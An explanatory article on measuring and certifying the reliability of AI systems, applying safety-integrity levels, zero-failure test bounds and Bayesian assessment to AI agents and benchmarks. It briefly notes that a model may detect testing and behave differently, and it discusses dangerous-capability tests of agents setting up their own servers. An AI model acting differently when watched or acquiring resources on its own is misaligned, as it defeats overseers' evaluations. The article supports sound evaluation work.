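# Measuring and certifying the reliability of AI systems and of people working with them

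## What reliability means and how engineers state it

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. The idea comes from engineering, where people have long had to decide whether a brake, a reactor shutdown system or an autopilot fails rarely enough to go into service. Makers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same decision about software that reads scans, drives cars and does office work, and about the people who work alongside it. They need to know how often the software fails, how often a person and the software fail together, and what evidence should satisfy a certifier, the body that formally confirms that a product meets a stated standard. The engineers' vocabulary and numerical targets predate machine learning and only partly fit it.

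### The basic terms

*Reliability* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the term as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". The interval may be calendar time, operating cycles or distance, and anyone who quotes a figure must name the unit, because "99.9 percent reliable" means nothing without "per query" or "per year". The conditions include the mode of operation, the stresses on the equipment, its surroundings and its maintenance. For an AI system, they are the range of inputs and circumstances it encounters in use and how often each occurs.

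Electropedia's entry for reliability as a measure (2015) quantifies this ability as R(t), the probability of performing as required from the start until time t. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, then R(t) = e^(−λt). A machine that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has about a 90 percent chance of getting through its first 1,000 hours without a failure.

Electropedia's *failure* (2015) defines a failure as the loss of the ability to perform as required. Severity is a separate label, ranging from insignificant to catastrophic. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) counts both loss of function and malfunction as failures. The distinction between the two matters for AI. A translation program that returns nothing has lost its function, but one that returns a fluent, wrong sentence has malfunctioned, and the reader may never notice.

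The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use. IISE's industrial engineering glossary, *Z94.16*, allows cycles, time, miles or events as the unit. For an AI system, the natural unit is often the task or the query.

A failure rate per hour is an awkward measure for equipment that sits idle until something goes wrong. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the example of a household smoke alarm, which senses smoke all day but may never have to sound. Engineers describe such a device by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. If the device breaks silently at rate λ and someone tests it at intervals of length T, a breakdown stays hidden for T/2 on average, so the device is dead for about λT/2 of the time. In *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, Alan King, a reliability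 specialist at ABB Consulting, considers a protective function that breaks down once in 25 years and that engineers test yearly. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.02. If the plant needs the function once in ten years, the harmful event happens 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years.

### How reliability differs from accuracy and from safety

AI developers mostly report accuracy, the share of tasks in a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) that a system gets right. Suppose two AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over several steps, both average 90% accuracy on 100 tasks. Agent A completes the same 90 tasks on every run, while agent B has a 10% chance of failing each task on each run. After five runs, agent A has completed 90 tasks without a single failure, but agent B only about 59. Agent A's owner can also give the ten tasks it always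 fails to a person, which agent B's owner can't do because its failures vary from run to run.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) builds on this difference. It splits reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the system's confidence matches its success) and safety (a limit on how bad the failures are). An accompanying essay, *New Paper* (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan), describes accuracy as broadly about the rate of failures and reliability as about their nature. This departs from the IEC's usage, in which the rate of failure is central to reliability. Average accuracy can serve as a per-task reliability figure if the test tasks come in the same mix as in real use and "correct" means what the user requires. A benchmark whose designers chose its tasks for difficulty meets either condition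 only by chance.

Safety is a different property from reliability. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, wrote in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes this line and partly disputes it. A dosing program that correctly applies a wrong formula thousands of times is reliable by its specification but injures patients. A railway signal that turns red at every electrical fault is unreliable, but its failures delay trains without hurting anyone. The article's objection is that reliable operation tends to be safer. This describes what usually happens, so it is consistent with both examples.

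A common way to combine the two properties is to multiply them, so that risk is roughly the probability of a violation times its expected severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives this formula for AI agents and adds that the severity of their failures is heavy-tailed, with many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. An average can hide the catastrophic ones, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent would still average well.

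### Targets in older industries

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as opening a relief valve when pressure climbs too high. It grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1, the least stringent, to 4. Each level sets a target range for dangerous failures only, stated in one of two forms. According to HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, engineers state a probability of failure on demand for functions called on once a year or less, and a failure rate per hour for functions called on more often. King and Intertek give the same ranges.

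| Level | Needed at most once a year: probability of dangerous failure per demand | Needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, and a year has 8,760 hours, so they roughly agree at one demand a year. At other demand rates, the choice of column matters. If the function in King's example faced 100 demands a year, multiplying as before would give two harmful events a year from a device that breaks down once in 25 years, which is impossible because the event can't happen more often than the breakdown. King's corrected formula for event frequency, λ(1 − e^(−DT/2)) with D the demand rate, levels off at λ as D rises. In an oil and gas project where operators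 expected about 22 demands a year on a pressure safeguard, the on-demand formula gave a requirement of SIL 2, while the correct one gave SIL 1, which is cheaper to build and maintain.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents working on their own in high-stakes settings need success rates of 99.9 to 99.999 percent before unreliability stops being an issue. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day belongs in the per-hour column, not the on-demand column, where the upper figure, one failure in 100,000 tasks, would match SIL 4. At that rate, the agent would fail once in a hundred days, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, which is some forty times too often for SIL 1. But the SIL limits cover only dangerous failures, and most of the agent's failures might be harmless. It would reach SIL 1 if no more than about one failure in forty were dangerous.

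Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA defines such a condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The target goes back to Concorde and British regulators in the 1960s. The regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. Adding up every hazard on an airliner was impractical, so they assumed at most one hundred catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

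Limits are looser for less severe failure conditions, on the order of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. Under FAA rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Demonstrating such a low probability by testing is a separate and hard problem.

Targets this small have to be judged against the amount of use. A fleet of 1,000 airliners of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would accumulate 90 million flight hours. Over that time, a condition that just meets the target would occur 0.09 times on average, so it would probably never occur. A consumer AI service with a billion uses a day passes 90 million uses in a little over two hours. If it fails once in a million uses, it fails about 1,000 times a day. Someone who uses it ten times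 a day has less than half a percent chance of seeing the failure in a year, so nearly every user would report that it never happens. To reduce this to one failure a day, the developer would need a failure probability of one in a billion per use.

### Combining parts

Engineers usually calculate a system's reliability from the reliabilities of its components. When every part must work, the parts are in series, and their reliabilities multiply. For example, a gas alarm might have a detector that fails on 1 demand in 100, a controller that fails on 1 in 1,000 and a siren that fails on 1 in 100. The alarm works with probability 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.979, so it fails about 21 times in 1,000. Reliability falls as more parts are added in series. An agent whose task takes 20 steps, each 99 percent reliable, finishes with probability 0.82, or higher if it notices and repairs some of its own mistakes.

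When a system needs only one of several parts to work, the parts are in parallel, and their failure probabilities multiply. Two detectors in parallel both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands. If the builder also adds a second siren, the whole alarm fails about 1.2 times in 1,000, mostly because of the controller. Judged by failure probability alone, the alarm has moved from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

The parallel calculation assumes that the detectors fail independently. If one detector failure in ten instead comes from something that disables both, such as dust or a bad calibration, the pair fails on about 11 demands in 10,000 rather than one. Engineers call these shared failures common-cause failures. Wrongly assuming independence causes a much smaller error for series systems. A series pair of such parts fails on between 1 and 2 demands in 100, however their failures are linked. A parallel pair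 can fail on anything from none to 1 in 100, and the upper end is a hundred times the independent figure.

The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and it does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of independence. They cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together. A second copy of a model that checks the first is a parallel part, but the two copies share a large common cause of failure.

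### Where learned systems strain the framework

These methods were hard to apply to ordinary software even before machine learning, because nobody can test every state of a complex program. For such systems the FAA accepts a disciplined development process, in which engineers write down the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. A learned system has no complete list of requirements. For example, no document specifies which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, or what makes a summary of a contract adequate. This is the most fundamental difficulty, because engineers cannot count failures without an agreed definition of failure.

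Pan and colleagues want that definition to cover how a system works as well as what it produces. Unauthorised actions and privacy breaches would count as failures even when the system completes the task, and so would a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning. A system would succeed if it recognised that its reasoning was unsupported and passed the case to a person. An evaluator who looked only at final answers would score several of these cases the opposite way, so two evaluators can honestly report very different results for the same system.

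Generative models can also answer the same input differently from one run to the next. Engineers can model this variation with probability theory, but one passed test is weaker evidence than it would be for a deterministic program, so evaluators have to run tests repeatedly.

Changing inputs are a harder problem. Aircraft engineers work with bounded conditions, and the FAA publishes accepted probabilities for some of the operational and environmental conditions an airplane meets. No comparable table exists for what people will type into a chatbot next year, and some of those people will try to make it fail.

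Developers also update these systems often, and a reliability figure describes only the version that was tested. Pan and colleagues treat evidence as valid only while conditions stay materially unchanged. They ask for the affected parts to be retested whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes.

The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, is still in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the third in early 2027. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* sorts AI techniques into three classes. It allows class I techniques without extra requirements, and class II techniques if they meet extra requirements in a companion document. For class III, it applies the safety integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the software.

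### The person and the software together

Most AI systems in serious use involve a person at some step, so the result that matters is the one the person and the AI produce together. The joint system is the AI component, the people who use or supervise it, and the procedure that connects them. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated repair procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair is wrong, though no component appears to have failed on its own.

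The reliability of the joint system depends heavily on the technician. In an invented example, the assistant offers an outdated procedure in 1 answer out of 100. If technicians catch nine in ten of these, one gets through in every 1,000 answers. If months of good answers have made them less watchful and they catch only half, one gets through in every 200, five times as often with the same software. The technician is a parallel part whose reliability depends on the assistant's, and people and machines may also fail on the same cases.

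Older standards give little guidance on the human contribution to reliability. BSI notes in the draft that a person can be part of a safety-related system, but that the document does not consider human factors in detail. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to quantify the probability of crew error. If specialists judge that a crew would recognise a warning and could respond without being overloaded, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly.

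## What tests without failures can prove

The most direct evidence that a system is reliable is a test in which it never fails, which engineers call a zero-failure test. But mediocre systems can also pass. A program that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on the length of the test.

### The zero-failure bound

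Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record would be. Testers usually rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time, so the highest failure probability they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the system fails less than about once in 100 trials. At 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If the system fails once during the test, the 95 percent bound rises to about 4.7/n.

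If a system's true failure rate were above the 95 percent confidence bound, it would get through the test without a failure at most 5 percent of the time. This does not mean that a system with no failures has a 95 percent chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely its failure rate was to be above the bound before the test.

Under the rule, demonstrating aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years to complete them.

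Road deaths are more frequent, but still too rare for a quick test. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they do no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Injuries and crashes are more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough.

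| Target | Failure-free use needed, 95% confidence | Failure-free use needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 tasks | 4,600 tasks |
| 1 failure in 100,000 tasks | 300,000 tasks | 460,000 tasks |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 6.0 million miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 422 million miles |
| 1 failure per billion hours | 3.0 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

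These amounts are minimums, and a system that only just meets its target will probably fail the test. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cover 275 million miles without a death only 5 percent of the time. Cars ten times safer would do so about 75 percent of the time. A developer who expects some deaths has to estimate the death rate instead. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

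Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, and commercial driverless fleets have since driven large mileages. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could demonstrate before selling the cars. Running 100,000 cars on public roads would expose the public to risk while the evidence was still being collected.

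### Why longer testing does not reach the highest targets

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone cannot establish ultra-high reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts.

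One shortcut was to fix each bug as testers found it and use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict the reliability of the final version. Butler and Finelli studied a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed its bugs, and fitted a line to the logarithms of those probabilities. Software that reads ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the fitted line, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

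*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, and the rest take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

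The second shortcut was redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version errs once in a million executions and the errors are independent, at least two versions err together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the probability could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

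Testing without a joint failure can't establish that two versions of a program fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail in the same hour once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would claim a joint failure rate 1,000 times too low. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

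Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception that matters for AI. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a first failure at their target failure rate falls from a million years to 16 days. They set such systems aside because flight software runs continuously, and they warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Many AI systems answer separate queries, and a developer can run millions of them in parallel, so the slow part is deciding which answers were wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, made the same observation about large-scale simulated testing. Once the number of tests is no longer the limit, the main doubts concern the test equipment and the procedure for judging results.

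Littlewood and Strigini's original argument used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate λ and updates it on the evidence. They first took an observer with no opinion, represented by a flat prior that gives every value of λ equal weight. A system with failure rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after t₀ clean hours the observer's belief has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). The probability of surviving a further t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over this density:

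∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can expect only an even chance of another 1,000. For a 95 percent chance, the failure-free test would have to last 19 times as long as the period being predicted.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that a flat prior is unrealistic, since it makes a thousand failures an hour as plausible as one a year. They also considered an observer with real prior knowledge who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. In one of their examples, this observer must put the chance at 46 percent before the test, and the test adds four points. For such targets, nearly all the confidence must come from sources other than the test.

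Later writers often said the pair had set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. The pair rejected this in 2011, because the limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available.

### Adding what engineers know before the test

Conservative Bayesian inference takes into account the reasons builders have to expect a safety-critical system to work, without overstating them. A full prior assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates, and few assessors could defend one in detail. Instead, they state only a part they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some value. Many priors fit this statement, so the assessor finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after the test and claims no more than that.

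Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Their assessor has confidence θ that the cars meet an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the death rate p that the assessor wants to claim. With no deaths in n miles, the least favourable prior has only two points. It puts probability θ exactly at ε. It puts the rest just above p, where a car is too dangerous but as hard as possible to expose. Confidence after the test is then

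θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

In their main example, p is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts 90 percent confident that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe as people. That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts 10 percent confident needs 476 million, more than the classical test requires.

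The difference is clearer in odds. Going from 90 to 95 percent means going from odds of 9:1 to 19:1, so the test has to improve the odds only about twofold. Starting from 10 percent, it has to improve them 171-fold. The conservative and classical requirements coincide when the assessor starts at about even odds, and an assessor who starts at 95 percent needs no test. The reduction in required miles therefore comes entirely from the prior belief and is no more trustworthy than that belief.

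The reduction in testing is also too small to make the highest reliability targets practical. To show a rate of one failure per billion hours, an assessor who was already 90 percent sure that the rate was a hundred times lower would still need about 750 million hours without a failure, or 86,000 years. No amount of failure-free driving can justify a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below ε.

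The method requires far more evidence once failures occur. To claim a death rate 20 percent below the human one after 43 deaths, the 90 percent assessor needs 79 billion miles, against about 5 billion by the classical calculation. The stated belief allows the good cars to be almost perfect, and the least favourable prior assumes that they are, because almost perfect cars would be very unlikely to have killed 43 people. An assessor can make the result less conservative by stating the belief in more detail. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the partial belief approaches a full prior. They also warn that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The worst case for "the failure rate is below p" differs from the worst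 case for "the next thousand uses will all succeed", and an assessor who uses one in place of the other can be too optimistic.

The initial 90 percent has to come from engineering evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, the track record of similar systems, and a simple safety subsystem, such as a monitor that stops the car. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional means because it contains no machine learning. A track record gives only moderate confidence. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time, if nothing else is known and the new project resembles the old ones. That would be just enough for the 90 percent, but few methods have ten confirmed successes at this level of reliability.

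The other sources also provide little evidence. In 2011 the same authors complained that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" about programs later turned out to be false. Users of IEC 61508 did not agree on what following its recommended practices showed about a system's reliability. Reliability is even harder to establish for a language model that does open-ended work, because a simple monitor can't recognise most of its mistakes.

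Assessors can also ask for less confidence at the start. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this idea to airliners. A successful type may make 100 million flights or more, while flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. The certifier needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than the whole lifetime, and those months then supply evidence for the next six. The approach suits AI products that a developer can release gradually, provided that someone would notice failures and could halt the release.

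### Where the assumptions fail

Every calculation so far assumes that trials are independent, inputs are representative, the system doesn't change and someone detects any failures. Strigini, in the exchange that Jones quotes, accepts that assumptions of this kind are normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a claim that fails even when every mile counts as relevant evidence will also fail under closer examination.

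Dependence between trials shrinks the effective size of a test. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 test questions by rewording ten originals, and the model handles all versions of a question alike. The test is then equivalent to ten independent trials. If the model makes no errors, the upper bound on its failure probability is 26 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for 1,000 independent questions. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper cites earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can substantially change a conservative assessment.

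Assessors can allow for unknown dependence between test results. When they do, and prior evidence is weak, further successes can eventually lower their confidence, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes. If successes may come in streaks, a system that isn't quite good enough can also produce a long run without failures, and a conservative assessor has to take that explanation seriously.

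A test can be worthless, however long it runs, if its inputs don't represent real use. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1 percent of real use but never appears in the test. The model could pass a million trials and still fail about once in every hundred uses. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to calculate its reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

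Evidence gathered in one environment can still be useful in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has operated through a winter and will now operate in summer, when 9 percent of situations are difficult instead of 14 percent. In the example, an assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 winter scenarios without failures count for about as much as 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

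A test record can show no failures because reviewers missed them. If each failure has an independent 50% chance of being caught, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If reviewers never catch a certain kind of failure, such as a plausible invented citation, the test gives no information about how often it occurs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that brakes when it classifies a car's plan as unsafe. A safe stop doesn't show that the braking was necessary, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it, and the simulation may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad also find that records that don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

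### What an update does to the evidence

Strictly speaking, an update resets n, the number of clean trials, to zero. This limits what a developer can show about a frequently updated product. An assistant with a million uses a day and a new model every month collects at most 30 million uses per version. Even if it never failed, the developer could not establish a failure probability below about one in 10 million before the next version arrived. A release test of 10,000 tasks with no failures could not establish one below about 3 in 10,000.

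Developers usually argue that the new version is at least as good as the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how an assessor's certainty about this affects the number of clean miles the new version needs. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, A's miles count in full toward B. At 99 percent certainty, B needs 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80 percent, it needs 170 million, more than twice what A needed from scratch.

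The last figure seems to make the task harder despite the extra evidence because the assessment of A began with 90 percent confidence that A met its engineering goal, while the assessor knows only that B is probably no worse than A. If the verification behind that 90 percent can be repeated for B, starting again is easier. A longer record for A can even weaken the case for B at the 80 percent level, because the better A looks, the more room there is for B to be worse than A and still too dangerous.

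Bug fixes raise the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a fix can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards can restore confidence. In some large, old programs, a fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Retraining a model changes more than most bug fixes do, and its effects are harder to confine to one part of the system. A developer who wants to keep some of the old evidence needs a specific reason to believe that the new version is no worse, and the assessor has to quantify that belief.

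### Agents that must pass milestones in order

In tests of dangerous capabilities, testers hope the AI agent will fail, for instance at setting up its own servers, so a clean record consists of the agent's failures. Since complete successes at long tasks are rare, testers may divide a task into milestones and run the agent several times from a prepared state before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such a record proves about an agent that can keep trying after release.

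One example uses a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini models each failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones. The goal is to show with 97.5 percent confidence that an agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task. An attempt here means one try at one milestone. The number of attempts the record covers depends on how a failure affects the agent.

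If the success probability p is the same at every milestone, the 40 failures give it an upper bound of 0.088, the solution of (1 − p)^40 = 0.025. Suppose first that every failure sends the agent back to the start. The agent then needs four successes in a row, which at this bound has probability p⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. In B attempts, such a streak can end at B − 3 points, so the chance of completion is at most (B − 3)p⁴, which stays below 1 percent up to 169 attempts. Adding up the streaks slightly overstates the chance of completion, and a computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185.

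If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. At p = 0.088, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8 percent in 10 attempts and 1.2 percent in 11. The same record therefore covers only 10 attempts.

The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. To show that a million attempts would have at most a 0.01 percent chance in total of completing a four-milestone task, testers would need about 1,200 failed runs if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if progress is kept. Agents that save files or keep passwords between attempts are closer to the second case. Checkpoints that save progress at only some milestones fall in between.

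All these figures assume that success rates in deployment are no higher than those in the test. This has to hold at every attempt, whatever the agent has done or learned before, and the agent must have no way to skip a milestone or take another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the test doesn't check these conditions. The assumption can fail if the prepared starting states differ from those the agent reaches by itself, or if the agent improves with practice. They cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

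A cause shared by many attempts also breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose a misconfigured server lets every attempt succeed in 9 percent of deployments, and every attempt fails in the rest. An agent that keeps its progress would pass two milestones in two attempts 9 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent if attempts were independent. Tests that start each run on a freshly configured server would measure the same 9 percent success rate at each milestone whether attempts within a deployment were independent or shared this cause.

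## Repeated tests of models and agents

Most AI systems fail often enough that testers can count failures instead of waiting for one. Testers usually run a benchmark and report the share of tasks solved. But if the system attempts each task only once, they can't tell whether it would fail the same tasks next time, which anyone relying on it needs to know.

### Counting successes over several attempts

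The main figure reported is usually pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k attempts. Pass@k suits work where someone can easily check the attempts and keep a good one, such as code with a thorough set of automatic tests. Pass^k suits a refund desk, where the system gets one attempt per customer and every attempt has to succeed.

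Agents A and B from the opening section both average 90 percent. Agent A always fails the same tenth of the tasks, so it scores 90 percent on all these measures, whatever k is. Agent B fails any task one time in ten, so it has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999 percent, a pass^5 of 0.9⁵ = 59 percent and a pass^10 of 35 percent. B is better than A if the user can pick the best of five attempts, but otherwise much worse.

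Testers never see the true success probability of a task. They run it n times and count c successes. It is tempting to estimate pass^k as (c/n)^k, but that is too generous on average. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, use the standard correction, which asks how likely k runs picked at random from the n would be to have all succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

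where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With five successes in six runs, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33 percent. The shortcut gives 48 percent.

### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues turn their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics, all of which run from 0 to 1, with higher values better.

| Dimension | Metric | What testers compare or count |
|---|---|---|
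| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across repeated runs of a task |
| Consistency | Action mix | How often the agent takes each type of action, run against run |
| Consistency | Action order | The sequence of those actions, run against run |
| Consistency | Resources | Variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, divided by normal accuracy |
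| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after changes such as reordered data fields |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio after rewording the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence against actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success carries higher confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | Squared gap between confidence and result |
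| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | One minus the average severity of the violations |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in half its runs scores 0. Agent A therefore scores 1, and agent B, with p = 0.9 on every task, scores 0.64.

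For calibration, testers sort the runs into bins by stated confidence. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate, and then they average the gaps, weighting each by its share of the runs:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate_b − confidence_b|.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues subtract both the calibration error and the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better. If agents A and B claim 90 percent confidence on every task, both have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, before subtraction. A could reduce this score to zero by learning which tasks it always fails and adjusting its confidence to match. B can't do this if its failures are truly random, so inconsistency also limits how predictable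 an agent can be.

The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, many of which require browsing the web or working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, with simulated customers and a database it can change. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the tests used the other 26. The testers ran each agent five times on every task, and also tested it with five rewordings of the instructions and with a 20 percent chance of injected faults. Results varied from run to run even though the testers minimized the models' random sampling where they could.

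Outcome consistency was low or modest for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents handled broken tools well but reworded instructions less well. Calibration improved markedly in recent models. Discrimination mostly improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, so an agent's confidence scores on GAIA could roughly match its overall success rate without showing which tasks it would fail. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

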